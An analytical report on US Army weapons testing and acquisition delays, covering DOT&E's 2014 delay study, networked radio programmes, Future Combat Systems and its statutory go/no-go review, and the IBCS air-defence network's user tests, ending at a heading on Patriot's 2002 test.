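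The Manpack's user test in fiscal 2011 also found an unstable network and weak voice range, along with poor voice quality. This time the gate limited the first production run to 100 radios. When the main operational test followed in fiscal 2012, some required features, including those that link one network to another, were not ready for testing. The Army made no full-rate production decision and again turned to a competition, but it kept working towards a conditional release of the old design. In June 2014 the general in charge of the Army's Maneuver Center of Excellence, which represents infantry and armour units, judged the radio too heavy, too hot and too short in range and battery life. He recommended that the Army stop issuing it to brigades.

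In both cases the user test found serious faults before the Army had bought many radios, and the full-rate review blocked full-rate production without ending the programme. Much of the later delay came from the decision to start again with competing products, which explains why DOT&E also listed programmatic problems as a cause of delay for both programmes.

In the limited user test of WIN-T Increment 2, one radio link could not send messages further than 3.5 kilometres, and no component type met its reliability requirement. The system then went through an IOT&E and two follow-on tests while the Army bought three low-rate production lots. The Pentagon approved full-rate production in June 2015, but only for one family of armoured vehicles, with more testing to come for others. Scheduling as well as repairs took up some of the four years. The user test started late because no unit was available,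 and the Army postponed the IOT&E to combine it with a larger network exercise.

THAAD's first six attempts to intercept a target failed, each for a different reason. A battery was contaminated in one test, a connector failed to release in another, and a software error spoiled a third. The test programme then stopped for five years while engineers redesigned the missile. When flights resumed in fiscal 2006, most succeeded, but targets were late and two malfunctioned, which prevented some of the flight tests in 2008 and 2009. The Army accepted the first two batteries conditionally in fiscal 2012, with faults in the radar, the launcher and the data-link messages still to correct. The programme did not expect to clear the last conditions until fiscal 2018.

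Spider, a fifth networked system in the update, shows how soldiers can expose a problem that engineers were not looking for. It is a set of remotely controlled munitions meant to replace some landmines. Its developmental tests concentrated on technical requirements and paid little attention to whether soldiers could operate it. Soldiers could not, and between 2005 and 2010 operational testers rated it unsuitable four times in a row, largely because the control software was too complicated. It did not pass until November 2012. DOT&E's table lists operational testing as the only cause of Spider's seven-year delay.

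Developmental tests do catch some network faults. The Army's Ground Mobile Radio was supposed to link 100 nodes, but its main network never linked more than 35 in a physical test. It also averaged about ten hours between serious failures, far short of the required 1,200 hours. The Army kept postponing the user test because of these results, and the Pentagon cancelled the programme after a cost breach.

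### What the counts can support

All 115 programmes were late, which limits what we can conclude from them. If testers also found performance problems in three-quarters of the programmes that finished on time, the figure of 87 out of 115 would not help explain why the 115 were late. DOT&E could have checked by coding some punctual programmes in the same way, but it did not. The 205 programmes it left out can't serve as a comparison, because they include old and secret programmes as well as punctual ones.

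DOT&E also had a stake in the findings of its briefing, which expanded on a 2011 analysis of 41 programmes. Inside Defense (2014) reported that the briefing could help the office's supporters in an expected fight in Congress over its independence. DOT&E's own staff chose which causes to mark, and they could easily have decided borderline cases in the office's favour. They did publish a page on every programme, so a sceptic can at least see the reasons for each mark.

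DOT&E's table marks which problems contributed to a programme's delay, but not how much time each one added. Suppose the army's drone network fails its user test because the radio channel overloads. The repair takes eight months, then the wait for a free battalion adds four, and a late budget adds another two. The table would show three contributors to the 14-month delay, but not that the repair accounted for more than half of it. THAAD's trouble with targets, which forced its managers to redraw the schedule and drop three flight tests, gets the same single mark as a brief wait for a test unit.

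The length of a delay also depends on which schedule it is measured against. THAAD was ten years late against its 1995 schedule but only two years late against the one its managers drew up in 2006. Some plans were unrealistic, and a delay measured against such a plan mostly shows that the plan was wrong. The managers of the Army's rebuilt Paladin howitzer assumed that prototypes would meet the reliability requirement on the day they arrived, so they made no plan for improving it. The official responsible for a guided artillery fuze admitted that its 18-month development schedule was "aggressive". The fuze was 63 per cent reliable in tests, against a planned 87 per cent, and full-rate production slipped by more than five years.

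A programme can also collapse before it reaches an operational test. Future Combat Systems did, so DOT&E recorded only programmatic problems for it.

A late decision doesn't always keep equipment from troops, either. The 2014 tables list the full-rate decision for the Air Force's Reaper drone as more than seven years late, with aircraft deliveries unaffected. The Army sent its Gray Eagle drone to two units in 2009 and 2010, before the IOT&E in 2012. It also bought Patriot missiles for years without a full-rate decision.

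Even with these allowances, the study is good evidence against the claim that weapons are usually late because of the tests themselves. DOT&E found problems with test conduct in fewer than a quarter of the cases, and never as the only problem. It would have to have miscoded a great many programmes for the conclusion to reverse. The study is much weaker evidence that every fault was worth waiting to fix. If the Army had skipped the Rifleman Radio's tests, the programme might have met its date, but platoons would have received radios with an unstable network. Most people would accept a delay to prevent that, but they might not accept one for a minor fault in something that troops need urgently. The study did not measure how serious the faults were.

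### The case that testing slows delivery

Critics of the test system mostly complain about duplication and about finding problems late. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its civilian staff and drop any functions that were redundant or not required by statute (GAO, *Weapon Systems Testing*, 2026). DOT&E's acting director, Carroll Quade, accepts part of the criticism. In DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), he asks for fewer test cycles and faster fielding, and calls for "more extreme measures" to reduce or even eliminate the separation between contractor, developmental and operational tests.

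This argument has some merit. If a contractor, a programme office and an operational test agency each run their own trials, they may repeat one another's work, and soldiers may not use the system until its design is expensive to change. DOT&E conceded this in its report for fiscal 2017, arguing that a more integrated approach could identify problems while there was still time and money to fix them.

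A test can itself cause delay. In March 2014, DOT&E's then director, J. Michael Gilmore, advised the Pentagon to cancel an evaluation of an interim version of the F-35 fighter. He explains in DOT&E's *FY 2016 Annual Report* (2016) that the evaluation would only have delayed work on the next version and confirmed what everyone already knew, that the interim aircraft was of limited military use. The Pentagon's acquisition chief agreed. Badly written requirements can also cause delay. The Navy's draft requirements for a new air-defence radar set a probability of success that would have taken hundreds of target missiles to verify, until DOT&E suggested measuring time and range instead.

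Gilmore's remedy for late discovery was to test earlier, and he began requiring an operational assessment of every programme before Milestone C. He cited a Pentagon estimate that it had spent $58 billion over two decades on major programmes it later cancelled. But he noted that programmes seldom have production-standard articles early enough for realistic testing. Quade's remedy is to merge the tests, which is compatible with Gilmore's if merging brings soldiers and a thinking opponent into the early trials. If engineers' data replace the soldiers' trial, the Army could easily field another system like Spider.

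The best evidence on whether milestone reviews slow delivery comes from the Pentagon's rapid prototyping and fielding routes, which have none. GAO reports growing evidence that programmes on these routes do not finish quickly, which suggests that reviews are not the main cause of delay. The Air Force began replacing the engines of its B-52 bombers on the rapid route and now expects to take 14 years from that start to reach an initial capability. The F-15EX fighter, which entered with mature technology, reached full-rate production within five years. This isn't a controlled comparison, since a new version of an existing fighter is an easier job than most, but it suggests that immature technology delays a programme with or without milestone reviews.

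### Delivery times and prototypes now

GAO's July 2026 assessment covers 75 major programmes. The 43 that had reached initial operational capability took 11 years on average, and 17 that had not yet reached it expected to take more than 12. The rest had no published date. Averages like these leave out cancelled programmes. Three programmes in the assessment reported that they had ended or expected to end: an armoured vehicle after more than seven years of development, a frigate after more than five, and the ground control system for GPS satellites after more than 13.

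In 2025 GAO found that six programmes had postponed initial capability by over a year, and in 2026 it found two. This drop overstates the improvement, because eight others had postponed an earlier step, such as operational testing or the full-rate decision, without moving the final date. They now have less time to fix any problems found in testing. Programme offices blamed immature technology, software faults and poor test results, among other things, which is roughly the mix of causes DOT&E described in 2014. The summary of GAO's June 2025 assessment also lists development delays among the reasons for rising costs.

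For networked systems, it is more useful to ask whether a programme tests all the parts together before it commits to production. GAO found in 2020 that schedules grew by 13.3 per cent in programmes that tested an integrated prototype of the whole system by the critical design review, and by 43.2 per cent in programmes that did not. Some of that difference may arise because simple systems are easier to assemble early, but the gap is large, and early testing has an obvious advantage because changing drawings costs less than changing a production line.

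GAO's 2026 figures do not show how many programmes test their hardware and software together in the field, because a programme that does so could still fail GAO's criterion. GAO asked 48 programmes whether they test an integrated physical prototype in an operational environment while it is connected to a digital twin (a computer model that updates itself with live data from the real system) or a digital thread (a shared record of design and test data). "Few", which in GAO's usage means between one and 16, said that they did or would. Only four of the 48 have or plan a full digital twin, and only seven have or plan a full digital thread.

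Future surveys may have less data to draw on. Hegseth's order removed nearly 100 civilian posts from DOT&E. GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had too much work and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes GAO's warning that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". If testers record fewer faults, a survey like the 2014 one will attribute fewer delays to faults, even if the weapons are no better. DOT&E has also taken down the links to 25 years of its annual reports, according to POGO, a watchdog group that has archived copies.

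## Future Combat Systems and its go/no-go review

Future Combat Systems (FCS) never reached an operational test, but it is still the clearest American example of a go/no-go review required by law. Congress ordered a formal decision in 2009 on whether the Army should continue with a network of crewed vehicles, drones, ground robots and sensors, and it listed what the Secretary of Defense had to find out first. The Pentagon cancelled FCS a month before the planned review. Six months after the cancellation, it approved production of some of the surviving equipment, which had just done badly in a user test.

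### Information in place of armour

The Army began developing Future Combat Systems (FCS) in May 2003 because its heavy forces took too long to deploy and its light forces lacked firepower. FCS was meant to give brigades lighter vehicles, whose crews would rely on the network to find the enemy before the enemy found them.

GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2008) reports that the Army had cut the design from 18 systems to 14 while its cost estimate stayed about the same. The 14 included eight types of crewed vehicle, two types of drone, ground robots, a missile launcher and small sensors that soldiers would leave behind to watch a perimeter or a building.

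The vehicles were to have three layers of protection. Crews would detect the enemy early enough to avoid being shot at. If the enemy did fire, an active protection system would destroy the incoming round, and light armour would stop whatever got through. The first layer depended on the network, so a jammed or overloaded radio channel could get a crew killed.

GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2009) found that the Army had started Future Combat Systems without fully defining the individual systems or how they would interact. By 2009 the cost estimate had risen from $92 billion to $159 billion, which would buy enough equipment for a third of the active Army. The software estimate had more than tripled, to over 100 million lines of code. The Army also kept changing the plan, bringing back four postponed systems in 2004 and postponing four again in 2006 (Francis, 2009, *Defense Acquisitions*, GAO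 testimony to a House subcommittee).

Boeing managed the programme as "lead system integrator", with Science Applications International Corporation as its main partner. It helped the Army write the requirements and choose the subcontractors, and it supplied two important pieces of the software. Army officials said they lacked the resources and flexibility to run such a complex programme through the usual process on their chief of staff's timetable. The Pentagon's acquisition chief eventually found that the contractors' fixed fee was too high, and that they could collect most of their incentive fees before showing that the systems worked together.

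### What the law and the Pentagon required

GAO proposed a go/no-go review in 2006, and Congress adopted the idea in the defence act for fiscal 2007. The Defense Acquisition Board, the Pentagon's senior panel on weapon programmes, had to hold the review within 120 days of the preliminary design review for the whole force. It had to assess three things:

- whether the Army's needs were valid and FCS was the best way to meet them;
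- whether the Army could develop and produce FCS within existing resources;
- whether the programme should continue unchanged, continue in a new form, or end.

Before answering the third question, the Secretary had to make a series of findings. The original act listed six, and the defence act for fiscal 2009 amended these and added four more. The ten findings covered:

- *Technology.* Had every critical technology reached at least level 6 on the readiness scale (TRL 6), and what were the main risks in each system and each part of the network?
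- *Demonstrations.* Had actual demonstrations, not simulations, shown that the concept would work, and that the software was on course to meet its minimum requirements?
- *Network tests.* Were the planned demonstrations of the network complex and realistic enough to inform the main decisions?
- *A damaged network.* How much protection would vehicle crews lose as the network deteriorated, at what point would the loss become serious, and how well could the network withstand attack and jamming?
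- *Money.* What would the programme cost, how reliable was that estimate, and could the Army afford it?

The main risk in relying on information instead of armour to protect the vehicles was that an enemy could disable enough of the network to make them unsafe. The questions about a damaged network were unusually good for a go/no-go review because they required the Pentagon to work out how much damage that would take.

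The law was less strict about how the findings should affect the programme, setting a minimum standard only for the technology finding. If the Secretary of Defense found that the network could not withstand jamming, he could still have continued the programme as long as he reported the finding to Congress. The main sanction was that, from fiscal 2009, the Pentagon could not commit production money to FCS until it had submitted the report on the review.

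Even that restriction had two exceptions. One was for "spin-outs", FCS equipment that the Army wanted to give to existing brigades early. The other was for a self-propelled cannon, one of the eight FCS vehicles, which Congress had been telling the Army since fiscal 2003 to field early. The Army planned to build 18 of these cannons about five years ahead of the other vehicles and use them for training, because none would meet the minimum FCS requirements or be fit to deploy. GAO worried that once a factory was making cannons, the need to keep it busy would become an argument against delaying the rest of FCS.

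In 2008 GAO also asked the Pentagon for objective, quantifiable criteria that FCS would have to meet at the review. The acquisition chief answered that August with a memorandum listing 24 criteria in five areas. Many were quantifiable. The Army had to have 36 small drones operating with a brigade, 22 small robots delivered to its test unit, five early cannon prototypes built, and 12 vehicle radios and 40 smaller ones delivered and working. Others covered completed design reviews, software tests and aligned schedules. The criterion for the missile launcher called only for "ongoing" test flights, so the programme could meet it even if the missiles missed their targets.

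GAO found that none of the criteria addressed whether the FCS concept would work. It did not dispute the value of the individual items, but it could not see how they would help decision makers judge the force as a whole. The Army could have delivered every drone, robot and radio on the list without learning whether a brigade could fight with them. Congress had asked that question directly, but the Pentagon left it out of its memorandum on what evidence the Army had to bring.

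### The evidence in early 2009

The Army expected to hold the preliminary design review in May 2009, and the Pentagon scheduled the go/no-go review for 30 July. GAO's March report compared the available evidence with the legal criteria. The technology figures came from the Army's own ratings.

| Readiness level | 2003 | August 2006 | July 2007 | January 2009 | Planned for 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
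| 7 or higher | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 44 |
| 6 | 10 | 34 | 30 | 37 | 0 |
| 5 or lower | 42 | 11 | 12 | 4 | 0 |

The Army was therefore close to meeting the legal standard of TRL 6, although Pentagon policy had preferred a higher standard for the start of development six years earlier. Thirteen of the 37 technologies at TRL 6 still awaited validation by independent reviewers, who had lowered one of the Army's ratings in 2007. Some of the improvement since 2003 came from removing technologies from the list, which had shrunk from 52 to 44. The Army had brought three technologies to TRL 7 in almost six years and planned to bring the other 41 there in the next four years.

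Three of the four technologies below TRL 6 were part of the network: the protocols that let moving radios relay one another's messages, a high-capacity radio signal, and a method for keeping friendly forces out of one another's way. The fourth was an engine. A brigade that depends on its network cannot fight without the protocols, but this problem is easy to miss if reviewers only count technologies, because 40 of the 44 had reached TRL 6.

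Army engineers maintained that any work beyond TRL 6 was integration, not technology development. GAO replied that leading commercial firms treat fitting a technology within the real product's space, weight and power limits as part of developing it. Even by the Army's definition, the Army should have done the integration in the first half of development, which had already passed. The Army rated each technology separately, so the readiness scale could not show whether the technologies worked together.

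The largest gap was in the size of the network tests. The Army had tested the network with 30 nodes, while a brigade might need as many as 5,000. Scale was a serious problem for this design because radios in a mobile ad hoc network relay messages for one another without fixed towers, and performance falls as nodes join. GAO concluded that the network's eventual performance was hard to predict. FCS relied on the Ground Mobile Radio, whose main network never got past 35 nodes.

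Other parts of the design did not meet their requirements either. The small robot had to run for six hours between battery changes but lasted 5.4 hours at best. The Army planned to have its first FCS units ready in 2015, but Army officials did not expect the network's radios to fully meet FCS requirements until about 2017 or 2018, and then only with more money and no setbacks.

Congress had asked for demonstrations instead of simulations, but the Army had demonstrated only pieces of the system. People, sensors and vehicles had exchanged information in small field trials, and the Army had shown that some crewed vehicles could drive and shoot. Nobody had tried to show a unit seeing, understanding and acting first, or planned to do so before the review. Congress had also asked a Pentagon office for a separate report on jamming, bad weather and a degraded network, due on 30 September, two months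 after the review.

The first major test of the network, a limited user test, was planned for fiscal 2012, at least a year after the critical design review and only about a year before low-rate production. The complete command software would not arrive until 2013. If the test showed that the network could not warn crews early enough, the vehicles might need more armour after engineers had finalized their designs. Congress would also receive a request for $5.7 billion in production money before seeing the results.

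By then the Army would have little money left to fix problems. It had already spent about 60 per cent of the development budget, and the most expensive work still lay ahead. GAO calculated that development costs grow on average by 4.8 per cent in programmes that start with mature technologies and by 34.9 per cent in those that do not. It treated the gaps as signs of an immature programme and did not claim that the Army could have avoided them. If everything went to plan, FCS would reach the July review at about the point where law and policy would allow a programme to start development, six years after the 2003 decision to start developing it.

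The Pentagon accepted all of GAO's recommendations but questioned how much testing it should require before low-rate production. GAO wanted the Army to test production-standard prototypes of the spin-outs in realistic conditions first, which the Pentagon thought was closer to the standard for full-rate production. GAO answered that the Pentagon's own policy required a demonstration with a production-standard article before development could end. Both sides had a point, since an army has to build some equipment before it can run a full operational test, but it needs only a few prototypes to find basic faults such as a radio that does not work.

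### Cancelled before the review

In April 2009, before the design review or the go/no-go review, Defense Secretary Robert Gates proposed ending the vehicle part of FCS and giving all of the Army's brigades the equipment that was ready. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2010) reports that Gates thought the vehicles' design, which relied on better information for crews to make up for lighter armour, did not reflect the lessons of close combat in Iraq and Afghanistan. He also wanted to lower the programme's risk, meet more immediate needs and deal with the contractors' fees. In June the acquisition chief cancelled FCS and told the Army to replace it with several separate programmes. The Army had spent six years and an estimated $18 billion without finding out whether the concept could work.

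Gates had in effect answered the law's first question, whether FCS was the best way to meet the Army's needs, but he relied on the experience of two wars and did not wait for the ten findings. Roadside bombs and ambushes in towns were good evidence against thin armour, because a crew can know a great deal about the enemy across the valley and still drive over a bomb. Those attacks were not evidence about whether the network could link 5,000 nodes, and the cancellation left that question unanswered.

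### A production decision after a poor test

The spin-outs survived. The Army put the first group of them into a programme called Early Infantry Brigade Combat Team (E-IBCT) Increment 1, which consisted of:

- a small drone that took off vertically, for use by companies and platoons;
- a small ground robot for looking inside buildings and caves;
- two kinds of unattended sensor, one for open ground and one for buildings;
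- a launcher for guided missiles;
- a network kit of radios and computers, mounted on a vehicle, to connect the sensors to the brigade's command network.

The Army had set the production decision for December 2009 before Gates acted, and the new programme kept that date. GAO had warned in March that the schedule left 12 weeks for three consecutive tests, including the analysis and any changes between them. After the last test, the limited user test, the Army would have eight to 12 weeks before the decision, though it had needed eight months to write up one technical test in 2008. Only four of the 16 vehicle radios planned for the user test would be production-standard, and the test would use substitutes for the handheld radios.

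A company of soldiers used the equipment at Fort Bliss, Texas, in August and September 2009, in four scenarios that each lasted 96 hours. Boeing (2009) announced that the test had ended and that the Army planned to give the equipment to seven infantry brigades from 2011. DOT&E, however, judged in *Early Infantry Brigade Combat Team (E-IBCT)* that none of the systems had performed well enough to send to units for combat. The drone flew well and its cameras worked, but it averaged 1.5 hours between failures serious enough to stop it, against a requirement of 23 hours. The sensors failed frequently, and their connections and images were poor. The robot could not operate far enough from its controller.

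The Army tested with prototype or substitute radios, so DOT&E could not evaluate the equipment on a secure network against electronic warfare. Congress had asked how FCS would cope with jamming, but the first FCS spin-outs reached their production decision without a test that could show this.

The network also spoiled pictures from a drone whose cameras worked. The kit cut down the pictures to send them, and they were unusable when they reached battalion headquarters. They could take up to 24 hours to arrive when the network was busy, according to DOT&E's *Early Infantry Brigade Combat Team (E-IBCT) Increment 1 Class I Block 0*. DOT&E noted that this was not the drone's fault. The drone could have passed a separate test even though the battalion commander would still have received its pictures late.

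On 24 December 2009 Ashton Carter, the acquisition chief, approved low-rate production. In a memorandum quoted in Government Executive's *Report reveals trouble with new Army combat systems* (2010), he acknowledged "large reliability shortfalls" and said he was aware of the programme's risks. He approved production anyway because of "the importance of fielding integrated networked systems to the current warfighter".

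The Army argued for speed on the grounds that infantry brigades were in combat more often than other units, were the most vulnerable, and were best suited to fighting in towns. For the same reasons, it had switched the spin-outs from heavy brigades to infantry brigades in 2008. A spokesman also defended a "test-fix-test" approach, in which soldiers try equipment early so that engineers can learn from them. According to Defense Media Network, the Army said that equipment from the first brigade set would be used in the initial operational test in fiscal 2011, and that testing of all the equipment would continue for two years.

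Carter gave a conditional go-ahead. He approved equipment for one brigade, including 81 network kits, and left out the missile launcher, which was still in testing. He limited the funding, required monthly progress reports and put off purchases for two more brigades until a second review in December 2010. In its report, DOT&E had urged the Army to make the equipment more reliable but had not asked it to delay fielding.

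GAO still objected, telling Congress in March 2010 that the Pentagon had approved production while acknowledging that the systems and the network were immature, unreliable and not performing as required. It wanted the Pentagon to approve no further production, and no unit to receive the equipment, until the Army had fixed the faults. The Army planned to equip the first brigade in fiscal 2011, so the same set of equipment would be used for both testing and fielding.

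### The second user test

The Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Ground Combat Vehicle (GCV)* (2011) records that the Army had to repeat the user test because of the first results. Carter cancelled the missile launcher in May 2010, before the second test, after the Army concluded that it was not cost-effective. Between the two tests, engineers worked to improve the reliability of the remaining equipment, and a developmental test in July suggested that they had largely succeeded. In September, a battalion with two infantry companies used the equipment in three 96-hour scenarios at White Sands Missile Range, New Mexico.

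The table gives the average operating hours between failures that stopped a system. The figures come from DOT&E's fiscal 2010 overview and its reports on the individual systems, including *Early Infantry Brigade Combat Team (E-IBCT) Unattended Ground Sensors (UGS)*.

| System | Required | 2009 | July 2010, developmental test | September 2010, user test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small drone | 23 | 1.5 | 107 | 3.1 |
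| Network kit | 112 | 33 | 79 | 79 |
| Sensor for open ground | 127 | Poor | 595 | 308 |
| Sensor for buildings | 105 | Poor | 503 | 157 |
| Small ground robot | 42 | Poor | 339 | 178 |

The drone, the sensors and the robot were all less reliable with soldiers than in the developmental test. The sensors and the robot lost roughly half to two-thirds of their measured reliability but still met the requirement. The drone's figure fell by a factor of 34. The user test recorded 19 of these failures in about 59 hours of drone operation. At the reliability measured in July, that much operation would normally have produced one failure or none.

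DOT&E traced four of the 19 failures to the drone's fuel system and the way soldiers filled it. Each of the four coincided with a crash. The drone had no fuel gauge, so an operator had to estimate how much was in the tank and type the figure into the controller, which then calculated the remaining fuel in flight. People familiar with the drone might well estimate the fuel correctly every time, and a test they ran would then never reveal the problem. Three other failures involved a lost radio link, perhaps because something blocked the line of sight. The Army had intended soldiers to carry the drone in their packs, but they never did because it was too heavy and bulky.

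The network kit averaged 79 hours between failures. A brigade would have 81 kits, so if all of them ran at once, one would fail about every hour. Even at the required 112 hours, one would fail about every 83 minutes. The kits took between 25 minutes and ten hours to start up fully, and commanders went back to their older radios when the new one proved unreliable for voice.

DOT&E found that only five of the roughly 4,000 images the sensors collected went from a kit to a higher headquarters. This was partly because connecting the equipment was slow and difficult, and partly because headquarters had little use for the images. DOT&E thought still images from these sensors had limited value above company level, and platoons and companies mostly viewed them on local controllers without the kit. More reliable radios alone would not have made the kit useful, because the test gave little sign that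 anyone needed its main service.

The sensors now met their reliability requirements, but their images were often dark and blurry, and soldiers found the sensors heavy to carry and hard to hide. DOT&E concluded that they provided little useful intelligence.

Only the robot, which one soldier could operate alone, was fit to field. Soldiers used it successfully on a range of missions, almost entirely without the network around which the programme was built. According to DOT&E, soldiers set up the robot's network connection on four of 35 tasks and sent one image through it in the whole test.

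### What the gates changed

The case for the statutory gate is that it made public how little the Pentagon knew while most of the money was still unspent. In March 2009, GAO estimated that at least 90 per cent of the total investment was still to come. Because Congress had asked about demonstrations and jamming, GAO could report that the Army had little evidence on either without having to argue that the questions were fair. But a separate law also required GAO to report on FCS every year, so much of this information would probably have come out without the review.

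It is harder to argue that the review stopped the programme. Gates did not cite a failed criterion, and he acted before the review could produce its findings. Congress had to consider the fiscal 2010 budget before the review date, so a Secretary who wanted to redirect the money had good reason to act in the spring. GAO's evidence probably made the cancellation easier to defend, and lowering risk was one of Gates's stated aims, but his main objection was to the vehicles. A Secretary who liked them could have used the same evidence to justify restructuring the programme with more time and money.

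Increment 1 is a better test of whether officials act on bad results, because this time they held the review and had the results. They decided to go ahead, and on a generous view, the conditions attached to the approval worked. The Army planned to equip nine brigades for about $3.5 billion, and Carter released equipment for only one before the second user test. The pressure to improve reliability also led to gains in the robot and the sensors. If Carter had refused, infantry units might have waited longer for a robot that proved useful.

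But the Army could have bought the robot without the rest. The 2009 results did not require it to buy a whole brigade's worth of network kits, and the initial operational test could have used a smaller set. The urgency of the wars better justified buying equipment that soldiers could use on its own than a network whose pictures arrived a day late.

The conditions also focused on the wrong fault. Carter's memorandum emphasised reliability, and the Army spent most of a year working on it, but in the second test soldiers had little use for the kit or the sensors even when the equipment worked. Requiring that a battalion headquarters receive usable pictures in time to act on them would have tested whether the network did what the Army was buying it to do.

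## Two air-defence systems: IBCS and Patriot

In 2009 the Pentagon approved production of a battlefield network that had just done badly in a user test. In 2016 the Army faced a similar choice about an air-defence network, the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), and this time production was delayed. IBCS is meant to replace the command system of Patriot, a missile system that the Army has fielded since 1984. By contrast, after Patriot's main upgrade did poorly in a 2002 operational test, the Army kept buying the missiles and took them to war the following year, even though the Pentagon had put off the full-rate production decision.

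### What IBCS connects

A Patriot battery's radar feeds only its own command post, which controls only its own launchers, so if the radar breaks down the launchers are useless. IBCS merges data from every radar on the network into one picture of the sky and lets operators assign a target to any launcher. One Patriot unit's radar can then guide another unit's interceptor, as CSIS's *Army Falls Behind Schedule on IBCS Development* (2017) explains.

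Soldiers run IBCS from engagement operations centres, command posts with computer workstations. Interface kits connect the existing radars and launchers, and relays extend the network to those farther away. According to Breaking Defense's *Crunch Time For Army Missile Defense Network, IBCS*, the Army wanted IBCS to replace seven separate command systems. It also wanted to add hundreds of Sentinel radars, which were not designed to supply data precise enough to aim a missile.

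The new hardware in a Sentinel radar is only a card that slots into a computer rack. The software is much harder, because different manufacturers built the radars and launchers, and each type needs its own new code. Boeing had managed the integration of Future Combat Systems, but for IBCS the Army managed integration itself and owned the design of the interfaces. Northrop Grumman wrote the central software.

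### The 2016 user test

By 2016 the Army had good evidence that IBCS could guide a missile to a target. Northrop's contractors had used it to defeat missile threats in two developmental flight tests in 2015. The limited user test, held in New Mexico and Texas from March to May 2016, had three parts:

- *Sustained operation.* Soldiers ran the system on three missions of 72 hours each.
- *Missile flights.* The Army held two live firings.
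- *Hardware-in-the-loop.* Soldiers used the real equipment against simulated threats.

As a condition for starting the test, the Army had required IBCS to run for an average of 31 hours between system aborts, which are failures serious enough to end the mission. DOT&E reports that it averaged six to eight hours. In early February the software also had 32 open problem reports in the two most serious categories. DOT&E warned that the system was not ready for Milestone C, but the Army went ahead with the test.

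| Measure | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average time between system aborts | 31 hours, to enter the test | 6 to 8 hours |
| Chance of 72 hours without an abort | 90% | 6% |
| Command post's average time between failures that made it ineffective | 446 hours | Up to 16 hours |

An air-defence unit may have to keep watch for weeks. If aborts happen at a constant rate, the chance of running for t hours without one is e^(−t/m), where m is the average time between aborts. With m at six hours, the chance of getting through a full day is e⁻⁴, or about 2 per cent. With m at eight hours, it is e⁻³, or 5 per cent.

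The first two results in the table are inconsistent. A 6 per cent chance of lasting 72 hours implies an average of about 26 hours between aborts, not six to eight. DOT&E compares the six-to-eight-hour figure with the entry condition, so it probably comes from before the user test, although Northrop's programme manager, Rob Jassey, attributed all the figures to the test. The difference hardly affects the verdict, because both averages are far below the 683 hours needed for a 90 per cent chance of lasting 72 hours. Even the entry condition of 31 hours was lenient, because a system that only just met it would complete a 72-hour mission one time in ten.

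The live firings went well. According to Northrop, soldiers destroyed several targets in an April flight test, including ballistic and cruise missile threats, and the company told Defense News that its accomplishments in 2016 "prove the IBCS objective, architecture and design are sound". That claim is compatible with DOT&E's findings. If a firing requires the system to work for one hour, a system that aborts every six to eight hours on average has an 85 to 88 per cent chance of getting through it, and the crew can restart the system beforehand. In a real attack the enemy chooses the hour, so the defenders need a system that is still running on the third day. A successful firing is good evidence that the radar data are accurate and that messages reach the launcher, but it is very little evidence of how long the software will keep running.

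Sustained operation exposed several faults that could easily go unnoticed in a short firing. Workstations slowed down and froze, and the median repair took about 13 minutes, which DOT&E considered long enough for several engagements to fail. For most of this phase, the screens showed multiple false tracks when only one target aircraft was flying, and operators struggled to identify the real track. Relays also failed repeatedly, and each time operators lost the use of the radar or launcher behind the failed relay.

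IBCS also could not work effectively on Link 16, a standard network through which American forces exchange tracks. The same aircraft appeared twice, and there was trouble assigning one of the two networks to report it. The user test was the first attempt to use IBCS with the Marine Corps' air operations centre. Soldiers could not coordinate properly with the authorities who identify aircraft and authorise fire, which DOT&E called a key function in air defence.

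It is debatable whether the Army should have started the test at all. The software was so unstable, and the operators had so little training on it, that DOT&E could assess them only on basic missions, and a large and expensive exercise left the harder ones unexamined. But the Army did learn things it needed to know before the production decision, because laboratories had not reproduced what happened when soldiers ran everything at once for three days. Jassey said of the test, "That was the first time anyone had seen it all together." The more serious mistake was scheduling that first time only months before Milestone C.

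### From a missed milestone to full-rate production

The Army had planned Milestone C for November 2016. In July it tried a new version of the software and found many more faults, and in August it put the decision on hold until Northrop corrected the software as its contract required. In December the Army's acquisition executive ordered a second user test before any production decision. According to DOT&E, a $240 million cut to development funding in the fiscal 2015 budget had already disrupted the schedule.

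An Army spokesman told Defense News that "unanticipated results" were not "uncommon" outside a controlled environment. By 2017 Northrop had completely redone the user interface and was running the software for days at a time in its own laboratory and the government's. It then prepared for a trial in which soldiers would use the software without firing missiles. The delay also affected Poland, which wanted IBCS for the Patriot batteries it was trying to buy quickly.

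The IOT&E was due to end by April 2019 under the programme's baseline, but it slipped too. The Army later planned to start it in autumn 2021, but software deficiencies prevented that, according to Defense News' *US Army's delayed battle command system begins operational testing* (2022). The article put the development cost by then at roughly $2.7 billion. The Army ran the first phase from January to March 2022 and the second from August to October. DOT&E's later account dates the start to August 2021, apparently because it includes the cyber tests that began that month.

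Defense News' *Northrop says IBCS successful in latest flight tests* reports that, according to Northrop, two of the flight tests intercepted three targets, in some cases under electronic attack. DefenseScoop quoted the Army's acquisition chief, Doug Bush, as saying in October 2022 that "things are going really well there". DOT&E judged the test adequate but put its findings on effectiveness, suitability and survivability in a classified report in March 2023. IBCS had a 6 per cent chance of lasting 72 hours in 2016, but because the later findings are classified, the public has no comparable figure for the version that went into full production.

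The programme received approval for full-rate production in April 2023, more than six years after the date first set for Milestone C. DOT&E's *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)* records that approval came with a conditional release to one test battalion in the United States. DOT&E recommended that the Army complete the corrections listed in the classified report and show that they worked. The follow-on test to check them was due to begin in summer 2024.

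In its report for fiscal 2024, DOT&E repeated the recommendation and left its assessment unchanged. The follow-on test, which was meant to show that the repairs worked, had moved to the spring of 2025. The Army was also considering sending some components overseas during fiscal 2025, which might delay the exercise that included the test.

IBCS will also keep changing after full-rate approval, because the Army intends to connect new radars and launchers to it in stages. An exercise in November 2023 included a new radar, but DOT&E found the exercise inadequate for judging operational effectiveness because the computer models of that radar were immature and unaccredited. Each new connection needs its own evidence, which could not have been available when full-rate production was approved in 2023.

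### Patriot's 2002 test

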